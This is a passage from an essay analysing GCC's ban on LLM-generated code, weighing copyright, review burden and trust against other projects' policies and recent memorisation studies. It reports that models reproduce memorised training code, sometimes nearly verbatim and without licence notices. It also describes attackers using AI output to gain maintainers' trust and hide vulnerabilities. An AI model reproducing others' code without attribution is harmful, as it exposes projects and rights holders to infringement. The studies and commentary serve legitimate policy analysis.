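For the EU, Albert cited three Court of Justice judgments for the rule that a work must be its author's "own intellectual creation", the product of free and creative choices. This is the right test, and the EU's software directive applies it to computer programs too. He was also right that the EU's AI Act does not regulate authorship. However, the judgments concerned newspaper extracts (*Infopaq*), a portrait photograph (*Painer*) and clothing designs (*Cofemel*), not generative AI. The Copyright Office's survey of other countries includes more recent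 evidence from a 2024 questionnaire, in which EU member states agreed that AI-generated content might qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant", and that purely generated works could not. So Albert's conclusion holds for the EU, but nobody can say with much confidence how much editing of an LLM's patch would be significant.

UK law fits his summary least well, although it may help his case most. He correctly quoted section 9(3) of the 1988 copyright act, under which the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for creating it. He didn't mention that the act defines such works as having no human author. The provision therefore gives works an owner without requiring human authorship and control, which is what GCC would need. If the provision applies to LLM output, a GCC contributor in Britain might own a patch that an American could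 not.

In 2022 the UK's Intellectual Property Office noted that no court had applied the provision on computer-generated works to AI. It is unclear whether the person who makes the necessary arrangements is the one who writes the prompt or the company that built the model. The copyright would last only 50 years from when the work was made. In December 2024 the British government opened a new consultation that included questions about computer-generated works.

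The law also differs between countries. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a man's copyright in an image he had made with Stable Diffusion, partly because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the results. The US Copyright Office would probably not count the prompts as authorship. Japan's guidelines treat the number of attempts as one of several factors. Since people copy and distribute GCC worldwide, the same LLM patch could be under copyright in one country but not in another.

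### What a cautious project could answer

Albert showed that the law doesn't require a ban as broad as GCC's, but the law he described gives projects a practical reason to choose one. In the US, authorship of AI-assisted work depends on the facts of each case: what the person put in, what the system added, and how creative the later edits were. A maintainer reviewing a 60-line patch can't see any of this, and is an expert in compilers, not copyright law. GCC's rule replaces that inquiry with the question of whether any of the code came from an LLM, which the contributor can usually answer. The rule inevitably excludes some patches that have a valid copyright.

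The rule also allows most of what the Copyright Office considers harmless. The Office says that people who use AI to brainstorm, and refer to the output without incorporating it, keep the copyright in what they write. GCC makes nearly the same distinction by exempting research and debugging. Albert had called a rule of "assistance allowed, generation forbidden" too simple. It does oversimplify copyright law, but it works quite well as a way to avoid doubtful cases.

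A project that takes copyright assignments has a further reason for caution. A message on the ghc-devs mailing list (2026) quotes OpenJDK's policy, which requires contributors to be able to grant Oracle rights in their work without restriction. According to the policy, whether users have rights in AI output is still being litigated. The FSF's assignments raise the same difficulty. But GCC also accepts the DCO, which does not require the signer to own all of the code, so code without an owner is less of an obstacle for GCC than for a project that requires assignment.

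A ban is also easier to reverse than a decision to accept the code. GCC can relax the policy at a later review if the courts start to recognize copyright in code that people write by directing an LLM. If GCC accepted the code now and the courts decided against copyright, its developers would have to keep the unowned parts or find and rewrite them, perhaps after years of other changes built on them. However, Albert believed that he could not have fixed so many bugs so quickly without AI tools, and GCC gives up fixes like his for as long as the ban lasts.

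For an ordinary patch, that drawback could easily outweigh the harm from missing copyright. Sixty unowned lines in the middle of a compiler would hardly affect anyone's ability to enforce the GPL. The ownership problem is a much better reason to refuse an LLM-written library, or to stop LLM code from building up over decades, than to refuse one good bug fix. If copyright also explains why GCC refuses the bug fix, the infringement problem is probably a bigger reason than the ownership problem, because a single copied function can have an owner who objects.

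## The case that the ban is about code quality

The French site Developpez.com presented GCC's decision as the latest in a series across the industry. In the headline of *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code*, it attributed these decisions to the poor quality of AI code. In the summary, it listed GCC with the Zig programming language and compiler, the web browser Ladybird and the game engine Godot, and gave poor quality as the recurring reason.

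This claim is about all four projects as a group, and it applies to GCC only because GCC is one of them. Developpez.com also called the contributions that GCC refuses "juridiquement significatives" ("legally significant"). Neither the headline nor the summary explains why a project worried about bad code would set a legal threshold. The argument works only if the other three projects acted because AI code is bad and GCC then acted for the same reason.

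The site had cited copyright as a reason for another ban a few days earlier, so it knew of that possible explanation. Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts free software projects, had decided to exclude projects made largely of AI-generated code. *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub* attributes that decision to legal and security reasons, including the unclear copyright and licensing status of such code. It's FOSS reported that Codeberg's members had voted for the ban by 358 to 144, and attributed it to server strain from AI crawlers, rising hardware costs and a growing number of low-effort contributions. The voters could easily have had all of these reasons among them. But because two outlets explained the same vote so differently, an outlet's explanation of GCC's ban is weak evidence of what GCC's developers were thinking.

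### GCC and the flood of slop

The German outlet heise had linked GCC to code quality in April, when the working group had just started. Its article *AI Slop or better code* reported that many open-source projects were complaining about a growing burden of "slop", low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. Heise explained that AI tools help experienced developers but also let people who can't program produce code that seems to work. Such code often fails to meet a project's requirements or contains vulnerabilities. In March the Linux Foundation had raised $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers cope with the volume.

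All of this was about open source in general. Heise said nothing about GCC itself beyond repeating the working group's statement of the problem, in which GCC had mentioned neither a flood of submissions nor any bad ones. The article also appeared three months before the ban, so we can't learn from it why GCC adopted one.

### Zig's bet on people

Zig has the strictest rule of the three projects on Developpez.com's list. On 30 April, Willison (2026), a blogger who follows LLMs closely, quoted it as banning LLMs for pull requests (proposed code changes, like GCC's emailed patches) and for comments on the bug tracker, including translation. Zig's *Code of Conduct* now also bans using LLMs to find bugs or fix spelling, paraphrasing LLM output, sharing ideas from brainstorming with an LLM, and talking about chatbots in the project's spaces. Zig's rule, like GCC's, includes no reasons.

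Loris Cro, who works for the Zig Software Foundation, explains Zig's ban on AI in his blog post *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). He notes that an open-source maintainer could often write a change with less effort than it takes to get a newcomer's version into shape. Zig helps newcomers anyway, because a few of them become trusted and productive developers. The project bets on the person rather than the first patch, much as poker players claim to play their opponents rather than the cards. Zig now gets far more pull requests than its core developers can handle, so they have to choose whom to help, and Cro considers LLM users bad bets.

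Cro had seen pull requests so full of hallucinations that they did not compile, and first-time contributors sending 10,000 lines at once. Other submissions looked fine, but some of the contributors denied using an LLM and then revealed that they had by passing on its mistakes as their own answers in the discussion. Cro called all this a misuse of the tool and accepted that a good contributor could, in theory, use an LLM. Zig turns those contributors away too, because it has plenty of other candidates who don't carry the risk.

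So defective code is part of Cro's evidence, but his argument is about whom to trust. It applies even to LLM code that works. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, is written in Zig, and its developers maintain their own version of the Zig compiler. According to Willison, they changed it so that Bun compiled four times faster, and did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. (A core Zig contributor later explained why the project would not accept that change, so the ban may not have been the only obstacle.)

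Andrew Kelley, Zig's president, came much closer to Developpez.com's explanation. On a JetBrains podcast, he called AI-assisted contributions "invariably garbage" and added that they have negative value because they take up reviewers' time. Slashdot's *Zig Bans AI Code Contributions Because They're 'Invariably Garbage'* took the "garbage" remark from Business Insider. InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026) summarizes his argument that automated submissions lower code quality and weaken the social ties between participants.

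Submissions that a project never merges can still have "negative value", because they can leave it with less good code. Suppose reviewers can check 20 patches a week, they receive 20, and half are good enough to merge. The project gains ten good patches a week. Then LLM users send 20 more, of which two are good. If the reviewers can't tell in advance which patches came from an LLM, they will check about ten LLM patches, of which one is good, and ten others, of which five are good. The project now gains six good patches a week instead of ten, even though it receives twelve.

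### Ladybird uses AI itself

Ladybird doesn't really belong on the list, because it has not banned AI code. Its creator, Andreas Kling, announced on 5 June that the browser would no longer accept any pull requests from the public, whether or not they were written with AI. Kling (2026) mentions in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that the maintainers use AI tools every day.

Kling had already used AI coding agents on a large scale. In February he described using two of them, Claude Code and Codex, to translate Ladybird's JavaScript engine into Rust. Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests* quotes his account of steering the agents with hundreds of small prompts and getting about 25,000 lines in two weeks. He also required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. If Kling thought AI code was inherently poor, he would hardly have put that much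 of it in his own browser.

Kling said he closed the project to outsiders because he could no longer judge much about contributors from their patches. A substantial patch used to take substantial effort, which he considered a reasonable sign of good faith. An attacker can now use AI to produce impressive work with little effort, earn the maintainers' trust and then slip in a disguised vulnerability. This is especially dangerous in a browser, which runs untrusted material from the internet on people's computers. He also wanted the people who add code to be responsible for it afterwards, and wrote that whether they typed it by hand was "beside the point".

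Developpez.com had reported this fairly accurately at the time. *Le navigateur Ladybird met fin aux pull requests publiques* gives AI and security concerns as the reasons and mentions that AI-generated code could introduce hidden vulnerabilities. By late July, however, the site was listing Ladybird under poor quality. A hidden vulnerability is a defect, but Kling was worried about code that looks good and about who sent it.

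GCC's ban would do little about that worry, because GCC still takes patches from strangers and an attacker could claim to have written one by hand.

### Godot's shortage of reviewers

Godot fits the list better. In February its maintainers complained that AI slop was becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing" for reviewers, according to PC Gamer's *Open source game engine Godot will no longer accept AI-authored code contributions*. Godot (2026) then announced that it would tighten its rules. Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI-Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 June.

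Godot's planned rules prohibit contributors from using autonomous agents or "vibe coding", in which a person lets an AI write the code with little supervision. Contributors also may not use AI to generate "substantial pieces of code", but they may use it for menial jobs such as code completion if they disclose it. They must write to maintainers in their own words, with machine translation if necessary, and a human must approve every change. Godot also planned to require anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests, whether or not they use AI, to get permission before adding a feature or restructuring much code. In mid-July, Godot's published *Pull request rules and guidelines* still had the older, milder wording, which discouraged the use of AI and prohibited only contributions made entirely by it.

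Godot's main stated reason was a shortage of qualified reviewers. The project admitted that it had this shortage before the AI boom and had managed to ignore it. AI then made pull requests much easier to write without making them easier to review.

Godot also worried about where its next reviewers would come from. Reviewing is tedious, and volunteers put up with it partly because they are teaching a newcomer who may become a maintainer one day. They lose that reward if the newcomer just pastes the feedback into an LLM, which Godot said can't learn from it. The project's third reason was that AI can't take responsibility for code, and that Godot couldn't trust heavy AI users to understand their code well enough to fix it.

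Godot wanted to keep out "low-effort slop", but it never claimed that AI code was generally defective. It came closer to that claim in its older guidelines, which state that human effort leads to "better and more relevant contributions". Like Developpez.com, Outlook Respawn simplified Godot's reasons by reporting that the new policies would protect code quality.

Godot's guidelines also raise the infringement problem. They warn that code from elsewhere, including AI-generated code, may be subject to someone's copyright or patents, and tell contributors to check the license. The ownership problem matters much less to Godot than to GCC. Godot uses the permissive MIT license to let studios build it into proprietary games, so the project loses little if nobody owns some of its code. Godot's developers could therefore agree with GCC's about the law and still give it far less weight, which makes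 Godot a poor guide to GCC's motives.

### The reasons compared

| Reason | Zig | Ladybird | Godot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective code | Yes; Kelley's main complaint | Only as disguised vulnerabilities | Partly, as "slop" |
| Review burden | Yes | Not a stated reason | Yes, the main reason |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes, with security | Yes |
| Training of newcomers | Yes, Cro's main reason | No; the project closed this route | Yes |
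| Law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In the general guidelines, not in the June announcement |

Poor code comes up in all three cases, but only Kelley makes it his main complaint, and he immediately linked it to reviewers' time. The reason all three projects clearly share is that they want someone accountable, who understands the code and will still be there when it breaks. Developpez.com would have been about right for Zig and Godot if it had written that the recurring problem was the work of dealing with AI contributions and the people who send them.

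In early October, the computer maker System76 banned LLM-generated content from contributions to its Linux distribution Pop!_OS and its desktop environment COSMIC, according to OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026). Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026) reported that System76's Jeremy Soller said the main reason was the extra review work created by first-time contributors, who were using LLMs to send unplanned changes that the maintainers rarely accepted.

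### Why a worried reviewer might choose a legal threshold

GCC's developers may have wanted much the same thing as Godot's, and borrowed a legal threshold because it was easier to apply than a judgment of quality. That would plausibly account for the words "legally significant", which are otherwise an obvious problem for the quality explanation.

A ban on bad code saves reviewers very little time, because they have to read a patch to find out that it is bad, and in a compiler that can take hours. A ban on long patches from LLMs lets a maintainer decline one after reading the contributor's disclosure and checking the patch's length. It is also more polite, which suits the friendly tone of GCC's policy, because the maintainer doesn't have to tell a stranger that the work is poor or argue about it.

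Other projects have had trouble setting a clear limit. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies for contributors in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. They criticized the vague terms that some of these policies use for when people must disclose AI use, such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful". Godot's ban on "substantial" AI code is similarly vague, as is the rule of NewPipe, another project in the sample, which generally prohibits using AI for new features and "larger code changes". GNU's figure of around 15 lines is approximate but much clearer, and GCC's maintainers already knew it.

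The other projects' rules also weaken some of the evidence for copyright that GCC's wording seems to offer. GCC's refusal of long LLM patches, even excellent ones, seems to point away from quality, but Zig refuses them too, and Cro's reasons have nothing to do with the law. He thinks the good LLM users contribute too little to justify the effort of sorting them from the bad ones. GCC's phrase "derived from" is also weaker evidence for copyright than it seems, because Zig bans paraphrases of LLM output without mentioning copyright. If maintainers distrust a patch because its author may not understand it, they have the same reason to distrust it after the variables are renamed.

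Godot's planned policy is even closer to GCC's. Both allow a little help from AI but refuse substantial generated code. They also require disclosure, accept machine translation and leave the final decision to a human. Godot gave reasons related to reviewers and newcomers when it announced its policy, so GCC's developers could have reached a similar rule for similar reasons.

But the adding-up rule makes GCC's threshold inconvenient as a shortcut. Searching the change log for a person's earlier LLM code will sometimes take maintainers longer than reviewing an eight-line fix. A limit per patch would have been simpler, and GCC could have directly banned splitting up patches to get around it.

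The policy also lacks the measures that projects worried about contributors tend to adopt. Unlike Godot's policy, it has no special restrictions on newcomers, who both Godot and Zig say take the most effort to deal with. And GCC lets people use LLMs for research, debugging and finding bugs, which Zig considers unacceptable. Someone who debugs with an LLM and then types the fix may understand it no better than someone who pastes it. GCC does require every contributor to understand their changes, but that requirement applies whether or not an LLM wrote them.

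Worries about quality don't usually lead to a ban. Hora and Robbes found that 88 of the 118 policies required a human to review the AI's work and take responsibility for it, while only 26 discouraged AI use. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that LLMs without proper guidance easily produce pull requests that seem correct but have major flaws, yet it still encourages contributors to use AI. Immich, a photo-management program, asks people not to submit LLM-generated pull requests because the code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. Both are popular projects on GitHub, and GCC's developers, who review patches by email, may have less patience for that back-and-forth. Still, they would have needed some reason to follow Immich rather than PyTorch.

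### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for the shortcut explanation would be a message from someone in the working group saying that it chose GNU's threshold for convenience. Early drafts would also make the explanation much more plausible if they showed that the group had considered limits of 50 lines or a single function, then settled on GNU's number because maintainers already knew it. The group's justification would have been the natural place to explain this, but it is missing.

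Evidence that AI patches had caused problems at GCC would also matter, such as how many the project received, how many it rejected, and how long reviewers spent on them. Cro and the Godot developers describe their bad experiences in some detail but give few figures. GCC's developers don't seem to have published anything comparable. Richard Biener was worried about convincing mistakes in neglected parts of the compiler, but he was describing a risk rather than bad patches he had already received.

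Thomas Koenig took a similar view in April, according to the machine-written digest GCC Newspaper. He thought patches with LLM-generated code needed special care from reviewers, and suggested that contributors include their prompts in the commit. Giacomo Tesio replied that his company already required this, along with the name and version of the tool, and that over time it had given developers a better sense of what could go wrong. Koenig's suggestion shows concern about quality among GCC's developers. But it depends on GCC accepting some of this code and reviewing it more carefully, and contributors aren't asked for prompts under the final policy.

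The review of the policy, due by the start of 2027, may provide better evidence. If the committee relaxes the ban because LLMs have improved or because reviewing their code takes less work, while the law is still as unsettled, then quality probably mattered a lot. The same would be true if the GNU Project decided that LLM code was legally safe and GCC still refused it. If GCC instead relaxes the ban soon after such a decision, copyright will look like the better explanation.

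Maintainers' everyday decisions could provide evidence sooner. Suppose a trusted developer submits a fifth eight-line LLM-generated fix, and it is correctly tagged and easy to check. A maintainer who cares mainly about reviewing time has no reason to look up the previous four.

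## The objection that human-written code raises legal questions too

The infringement problem explains GCC's refusal of a single good patch better than the ownership problem does, but people copy code too. Commenters on the Russian news site OpenNET (2026) objected that programmers reuse other people's code and forget where they got it, and that some submit code that belongs to their employer. They asked why GCC singles out AI when it accepts these programmers' work.

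In the Slashdot discussion of Borisov's article, a commenter named Junta made nearly the same comparison. When someone asked how maintainers would recognize AI code once it improved, Junta answered that they can't, just as they can't know whether a contributor took code from a closed-source employer without permission. Junta thought a project could still have a rule and enforce it in obvious cases.

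### How far the comparison holds

GCC's review process is good at finding out whether a patch works, but GCC mostly takes the contributor's word for where human-written code came from. Few contributors are likely to know much about copyright. In a survey of 574 developers cited in *DevLicOps* (2025), a framework for managing the licensing risks of AI code, only 68 had any formal training in copyright law or the legal side of code generation.

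*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) repeats a warning that "license laundering", in which someone republishes code under a license its owner never gave it, is common online. Even a careful programmer who copies such code can sign GCC's paperwork in good faith and still infringe.

People also copy without realizing it. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", although it accepted that he had done so subconsciously.

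In one well-known case, a programmer reused a former employer's code. Joshua Bloch wrote a nine-line function called rangeCheck while working at Sun. He later moved to Google, and the same lines ended up in Android. Oracle, which had bought Sun, sued Google, and in 2012 a jury found that the nine lines infringed Oracle's copyright. Oracle got no damages for them, but *Oracle v. Google* went on for years over other parts of Java.

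The objection is right that human authorship doesn't make code legally safe. Its strongest form is that GCC should treat contributors consistently. GCC has accepted this risk for decades by letting contributors vouch for their own work, and a developer who uses an LLM is willing to do the same. If GCC doesn't trust that developer's signature, it needs to explain why other contributors' signatures are more reliable.

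### What a signature is worth

A DCO signature, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, doesn't protect GCC from a claim by the code's real owner. Under US law, infringing by honest mistake is still infringement, though the mistake may reduce the damages. GCC would have to remove the code or get a license for it, even if the contributor had signed in good faith. The signature is useful because it makes contributors think about where their code came from before they send it, and gives GCC someone to ask if there is a complaint.

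Suppose a company claims that a 60-line function in GCC is a copy of one in its own compiler. A developer who wrote the function by hand can explain how she wrote it and say whether she ever worked for the company or saw its source code. She may still have drafts. Her memory may be unreliable, as Harrison's was, but her account matters legally because someone who independently writes the same code has not infringed. Unless the company has direct evidence of copying, it will normally have to show that she had access to the original.

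A contributor who got the function from an LLM can describe the prompt and the tests but not what the model was trained on, because the makers of commercial models don't publish their training data. One Slashdot commenter said that the AI can't claim never to have seen the code. Another said that the training data surely includes some leaked proprietary code, in which case even a company that never published its compiler might be able to argue that the model had access to it.

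The wording of the DCO makes the problem worse because it requires more certainty than an LLM user has. The user would most naturally claim to have created the patch at least in part, and that option, unlike the one for code based on earlier work, isn't limited to the best of the signer's knowledge.

The OpenNET commenters' three examples differ in what the contributor knows about the code's origin. Employer-owned code is the easiest to deal with, because contributors know who employs them and can ask permission. The FSF also asks many employed programmers who assign their copyright to get a disclaimer from their employer. Deliberate copying is dishonest, but the person doing it knows where the code came from. Forgotten copying is the closest to the LLM case, since neither the programmer nor the LLM user can name the source. However, an LLM user never knew the source, whereas most programmers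 writing a compiler patch remember where it came from.

Nurgled, another commenter in the Slashdot discussion, thought that policies like GCC's are mainly meant to shift liability. If someone submits LLM code anyway and it turns out to infringe, GCC can say that it banned such code and blame the contributor, though this may not work in court. GCC can also say it was deceived if a human contributor lies about copying, but not if it accepts a long patch with an "Assisted-by:" tag, because it knew that the contributor had no way to check whether the code was copied.

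Much of the difference comes from the secrecy of training data, but some developers of open models publish theirs. A contributor using one of those models could search the data for a match and sign with more confidence. GCC's policy makes no exception for such models. An exception would be hard to administer, and a match might still be labeled with the wrong license, but it would answer much of Wakely's argument in April that nobody can vouch for what they can't check.

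Software can help a little with other models. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can check its output against public code and block matches. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that looks for the likely origin and license of generated code. But a search of public code can't find copies of private code, and simple text matching can miss copies the model has reworded.

### How often models copy code

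Albert and Wakely argued about this in April with little evidence besides a study by GitHub and a paper about books. Better evidence on code appeared in the following months.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on functions of 10 to 50 lines, about the size of many patches that GCC's rule affects. The functions came from the models' training data and covered Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The researchers kept only functions with meaningful logic that an author might want to protect, usually 5,000 from each dataset. They gave each model the first line of a function and some of the code before it, and let the model write the rest.

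A match alone doesn't prove that the model memorized the code, because there may be only one sensible way to write a short function. So the researchers ran the same test on a version of each model that had not been through the training stage in question. The largest model closely reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions, but the version without that training reproduced 1.2%. The researchers counted a function as memorized only if the model reproduced it and the version without that training didn't. By that measure, the models had memorized between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word.

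They also looked for functions that a model had rewritten in different words but with the same behavior. An AI agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs and compared the results. Another 0.3% to 3.4% of functions behaved the same way in at least 80% of the runs but had quite different text, so a filter that looks for matching text would miss them.

Most of these rewritten functions probably wouldn't infringe anyone's copyright, because copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. US courts can find infringement without literal copying, but one test they use excludes ideas and other unprotected elements before comparing the programs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) points out that this makes non-literal copying hard to prove. The lower figures, for nearly identical text, are therefore more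 relevant to GCC.

If these rates applied to GCC, 1,000 functions from an LLM would include between three and ten close copies. The true number could be much lower, because the researchers gave the models a strong hint: the code that came just before each function in the training data. A developer fixing a new bug in GCC usually gives the model code that has no published continuation. But the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters and memorized more than a smaller model from the same family, so the most capable commercial models may memorize more.

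*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build whole programs from a specification, suggests that they sometimes reproduce existing code. Each of its 186 tasks is based on a public GitHub repository. The researchers cut the agents' code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (names, symbols and other small pieces of code) and counted how many also appeared in the original repository. For Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, more than half of the runs matched in 30 tasks and more than three-quarters in 13, with a maximum of 98%.

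Some overlap is inevitable when two programs follow the same specification, but 98% is very hard to explain that way. The copying didn't reliably produce a working program, so code that fails its tests may still be copied. Still, recreating a published program is close to the worst case for copying. The nearest equivalent at GCC would be asking an LLM to add an optimization that LLVM already has. GCC can lawfully use LLVM's code, but it has to keep the license notices, which an LLM might leave out.

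Contributors can't rule out copying by running the prompt again. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, explains that a model may reproduce 50 tokens of a work exactly in one run and give different text in hundreds of others. Many of those outputs are near-copies. The amount of copying also depends on the model, the work and the test, so no single percentage applies to every LLM.

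None of these studies gave people the same tasks, so they don't show whether LLM users submit more copied code than other contributors do. I would guess that they do, if only because LLMs have been trained on, and have partly memorized, more code than any person has read. But the difference could be small for GCC's ordinary bug fixes.

*"Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* (Nicola, 2026), a February message to developers of the mapping program QGIS, gives a good example of LLM work that isn't simple copying. An LLM had built a C compiler in the Rust language that could compile Linux. Nicola argued that it could not have reproduced GCC, even if GCC was in its training data, because none of the few existing compilers that could compile Linux were written in Rust. The example shows that LLMs can do more than repeat their training data, but any particular function could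 still be copied.

### The cases against OpenAI and GitHub

The clearest court ruling that an LLM had copied protected work concerns song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the models' parameters and by reproducing them for ChatGPT users.

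The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose its use of the lyrics and the resulting revenue, and to pay damages. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that each further violation could cost up to €250,000. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts the decision with a recent British ruling that an AI model is not itself an infringing copy.

For GCC, the more important part of the ruling is that the Munich court held the company operating the model, not its users, mainly responsible for the output. That might reassure a developer who receives copied code from a chatbot, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a project that publishes the code, because publishing means making and distributing new copies. GEMA has a second case, against the music generator Suno, and according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, GEMA also wants license fees for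 what users do with the output, such as making it available to the public.

Lyrics are also an easier case than code. A song has one correct text, which appears on many websites, and almost every line of it is creative, whereas much of a compiler function is determined by what it has to do. The ruling was also not final. Observers expected OpenAI to appeal, and no decision by a higher court seems to have been reported. A Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, could settle some of the same questions for the whole EU.

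The lawsuit over GitHub Copilot is about code, but it has settled less. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in *Doe v. GitHub*. They argued that Copilot reproduced their code without the accompanying names and license notices, and that this violated both the open-source licenses and a US law against removing such information. They didn't bring an ordinary claim for copyright infringement.

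In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim about removed notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let the claim about broken licenses continue. The programmers appealed the question of whether a copy has to be identical, and in 2025 the appeal was still pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

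The dismissal gives some support to the view that copying is rare in practice. But it was based on one particular law, and an ordinary infringement claim doesn't require an identical copy. Neither lawsuit is against someone who merely used an LLM's output, so they don't show how a court would treat a project in GCC's position.

Some AI companies promise to cover their customers' legal costs if the output infringes. This is of limited help to GCC because the customer is the contributor or the contributor's employer. *DevLicOps* also warns that editing the code may void the protection, and a GCC contributor would nearly always have to edit it.

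Junta thought the practical risk was low for another reason. Most of the code in the training data is open source, and its owners rarely have the money to find and sue infringers. If they do complain, a project can usually add the missing credit or rewrite the code. Another commenter, stripes, was more worried because anyone can search GCC's code. A company like Intel, which sells its own compiler, could look for similarities, and it could find code copied by a person in the same way.

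Oracle's nine lines would fall below GCC's threshold of about 15, so GCC could accept an LLM-generated patch of that size even though a court has found that copying that much code can infringe. The threshold only limits how much copied code one patch can contain.

### Code that nobody owns

The objection is much weaker against the other legal argument for the ban, that LLM output may have no copyright for anyone to license. Human-written code nearly always has an owner. If a contributor signs for code that belongs to their employer, the employer can fix the problem by signing too, whereas code with no author has no owner who could sign.

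Some human-written code has no copyright. US government employees create works that have no copyright in the United States, and GNU has long let people disclaim copyright in small changes. So free software projects can accept some unowned code, but it is rare among human contributions.

### The Conservancy's alternative to a ban

In June 2026, a month before GCC announced its policy, the Software Freedom Conservancy proposed a way to accept LLM code without ignoring these problems. The Conservancy is a US nonprofit that supports free software projects and takes action against companies that violate copyleft licenses. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* advise people who have already decided to use an LLM for free and open-source software (FOSS), or whose employers have told them to.

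The Conservancy supports projects that refuse all LLM contributions, and asks them to turn people away gently, as they would someone who sent a weak first patch. It also wants projects not to shun contributors who use LLMs. It dislikes proprietary tools but considers them an acceptable compromise when they can greatly speed up work on free software.

The Conservancy calls full disclosure a "moral imperative". It says contributors should state in the commit log, in a machine-readable form, which AI system and version they used and briefly how it helped. It says they should also study the code closely before submitting it, and keep their prompts and other records of the session. It wants people to archive those records as if they were part of the source code.

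A contributor can't learn from any of this whether the model copied something, but the records would make a complaint easier to deal with. If researchers found that a certain version of a model reproduced a proprietary library, a project could search its history for that version and check the patches. The prompts would show whether the contributor had asked for a fix to GCC's own code or had pasted in a function from another compiler and asked for something similar. Evidence of pasted code could help the company that was suing, which a cautious project might not welcome, but the project would at least find out what had happened.

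GCC already requires disclosure for the LLM code it accepts. It could have extended that requirement to longer patches and asked for the prompts too, which is close to what Thomas Koenig suggested in April. That policy would help a project trace and remove bad code later, while GCC's ban suits a project that wants to avoid that work.

The Software Freedom Conservancy advises people not to jump to conclusions about whether LLMs destroy copyleft, because courts may need years to answer the main questions. In the meantime, it recommends using copyleft licenses for generated code wherever possible. It also argues that when someone asks an LLM to patch a copyleft program, the patch must carry the program's license. For GCC that would mean the GPL, much as Jerry D had argued. This argument concerns the code the user gives the model, and the Conservancy says the obligations arising from the training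 data remain undecided.

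## The objection that large projects already accept AI code

Commenters on OpenNET also objected that large projects already accept AI code, so GCC's refusal is futile or harmful. Christopher Albert had warned in April that GCC might fall behind projects with more pragmatic rules. The Linux kernel does accept LLM-generated code, and so does LLVM, GCC's main rival. But other large projects refuse it, and neither the kernel nor LLVM seems to have an answer to Jonathan Wakely's question about how anyone can vouch for such code.

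### The Linux kernel's rules

A ban never looked likely in the Linux kernel. In 2025 LWN, a news site that follows kernel development, quoted the developer Kees Cook calling a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the maintainers agreed at their summit in late 2025 that a person must be responsible for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to document this but did not commit to enforcing it.

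The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with Linux 7.0, requires all code to be compatible with version 2 of the GPL and states that only humans can certify the DCO. Whoever submits a patch must review any AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license, and take full responsibility for it. GCC has the same rule about who may sign. But the kernel doesn't limit how much LLM code a person can sign for, and the document doesn't explain how to find out whether the LLM copied a function from someone else. Kernel contributors who submit LLM code therefore give an assurance that Wakely thought no LLM user could honestly give.

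The document is much more specific about quality. It tells an AI assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix and check that the fix works, because maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. Godot's maintainers had a similar complaint about review burden and decided to ban substantial AI code, whereas the kernel's developers wrote instructions for the AI.

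### The disclosure rule that few people followed

GCC took its "Assisted-by:" tag from the same debate, so the tag's history in the kernel is relevant to GCC. In March Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noticed that the main guide for contributors didn't mention the new requirement and added a short reminder (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*). In July the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising (Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). Corbet said in the discussion that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches.

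Another patch that month proposed removing the requirement altogether, partly because it wasn't clear why the kernel wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that the tag was already useful in the parts of the kernel he looks after.

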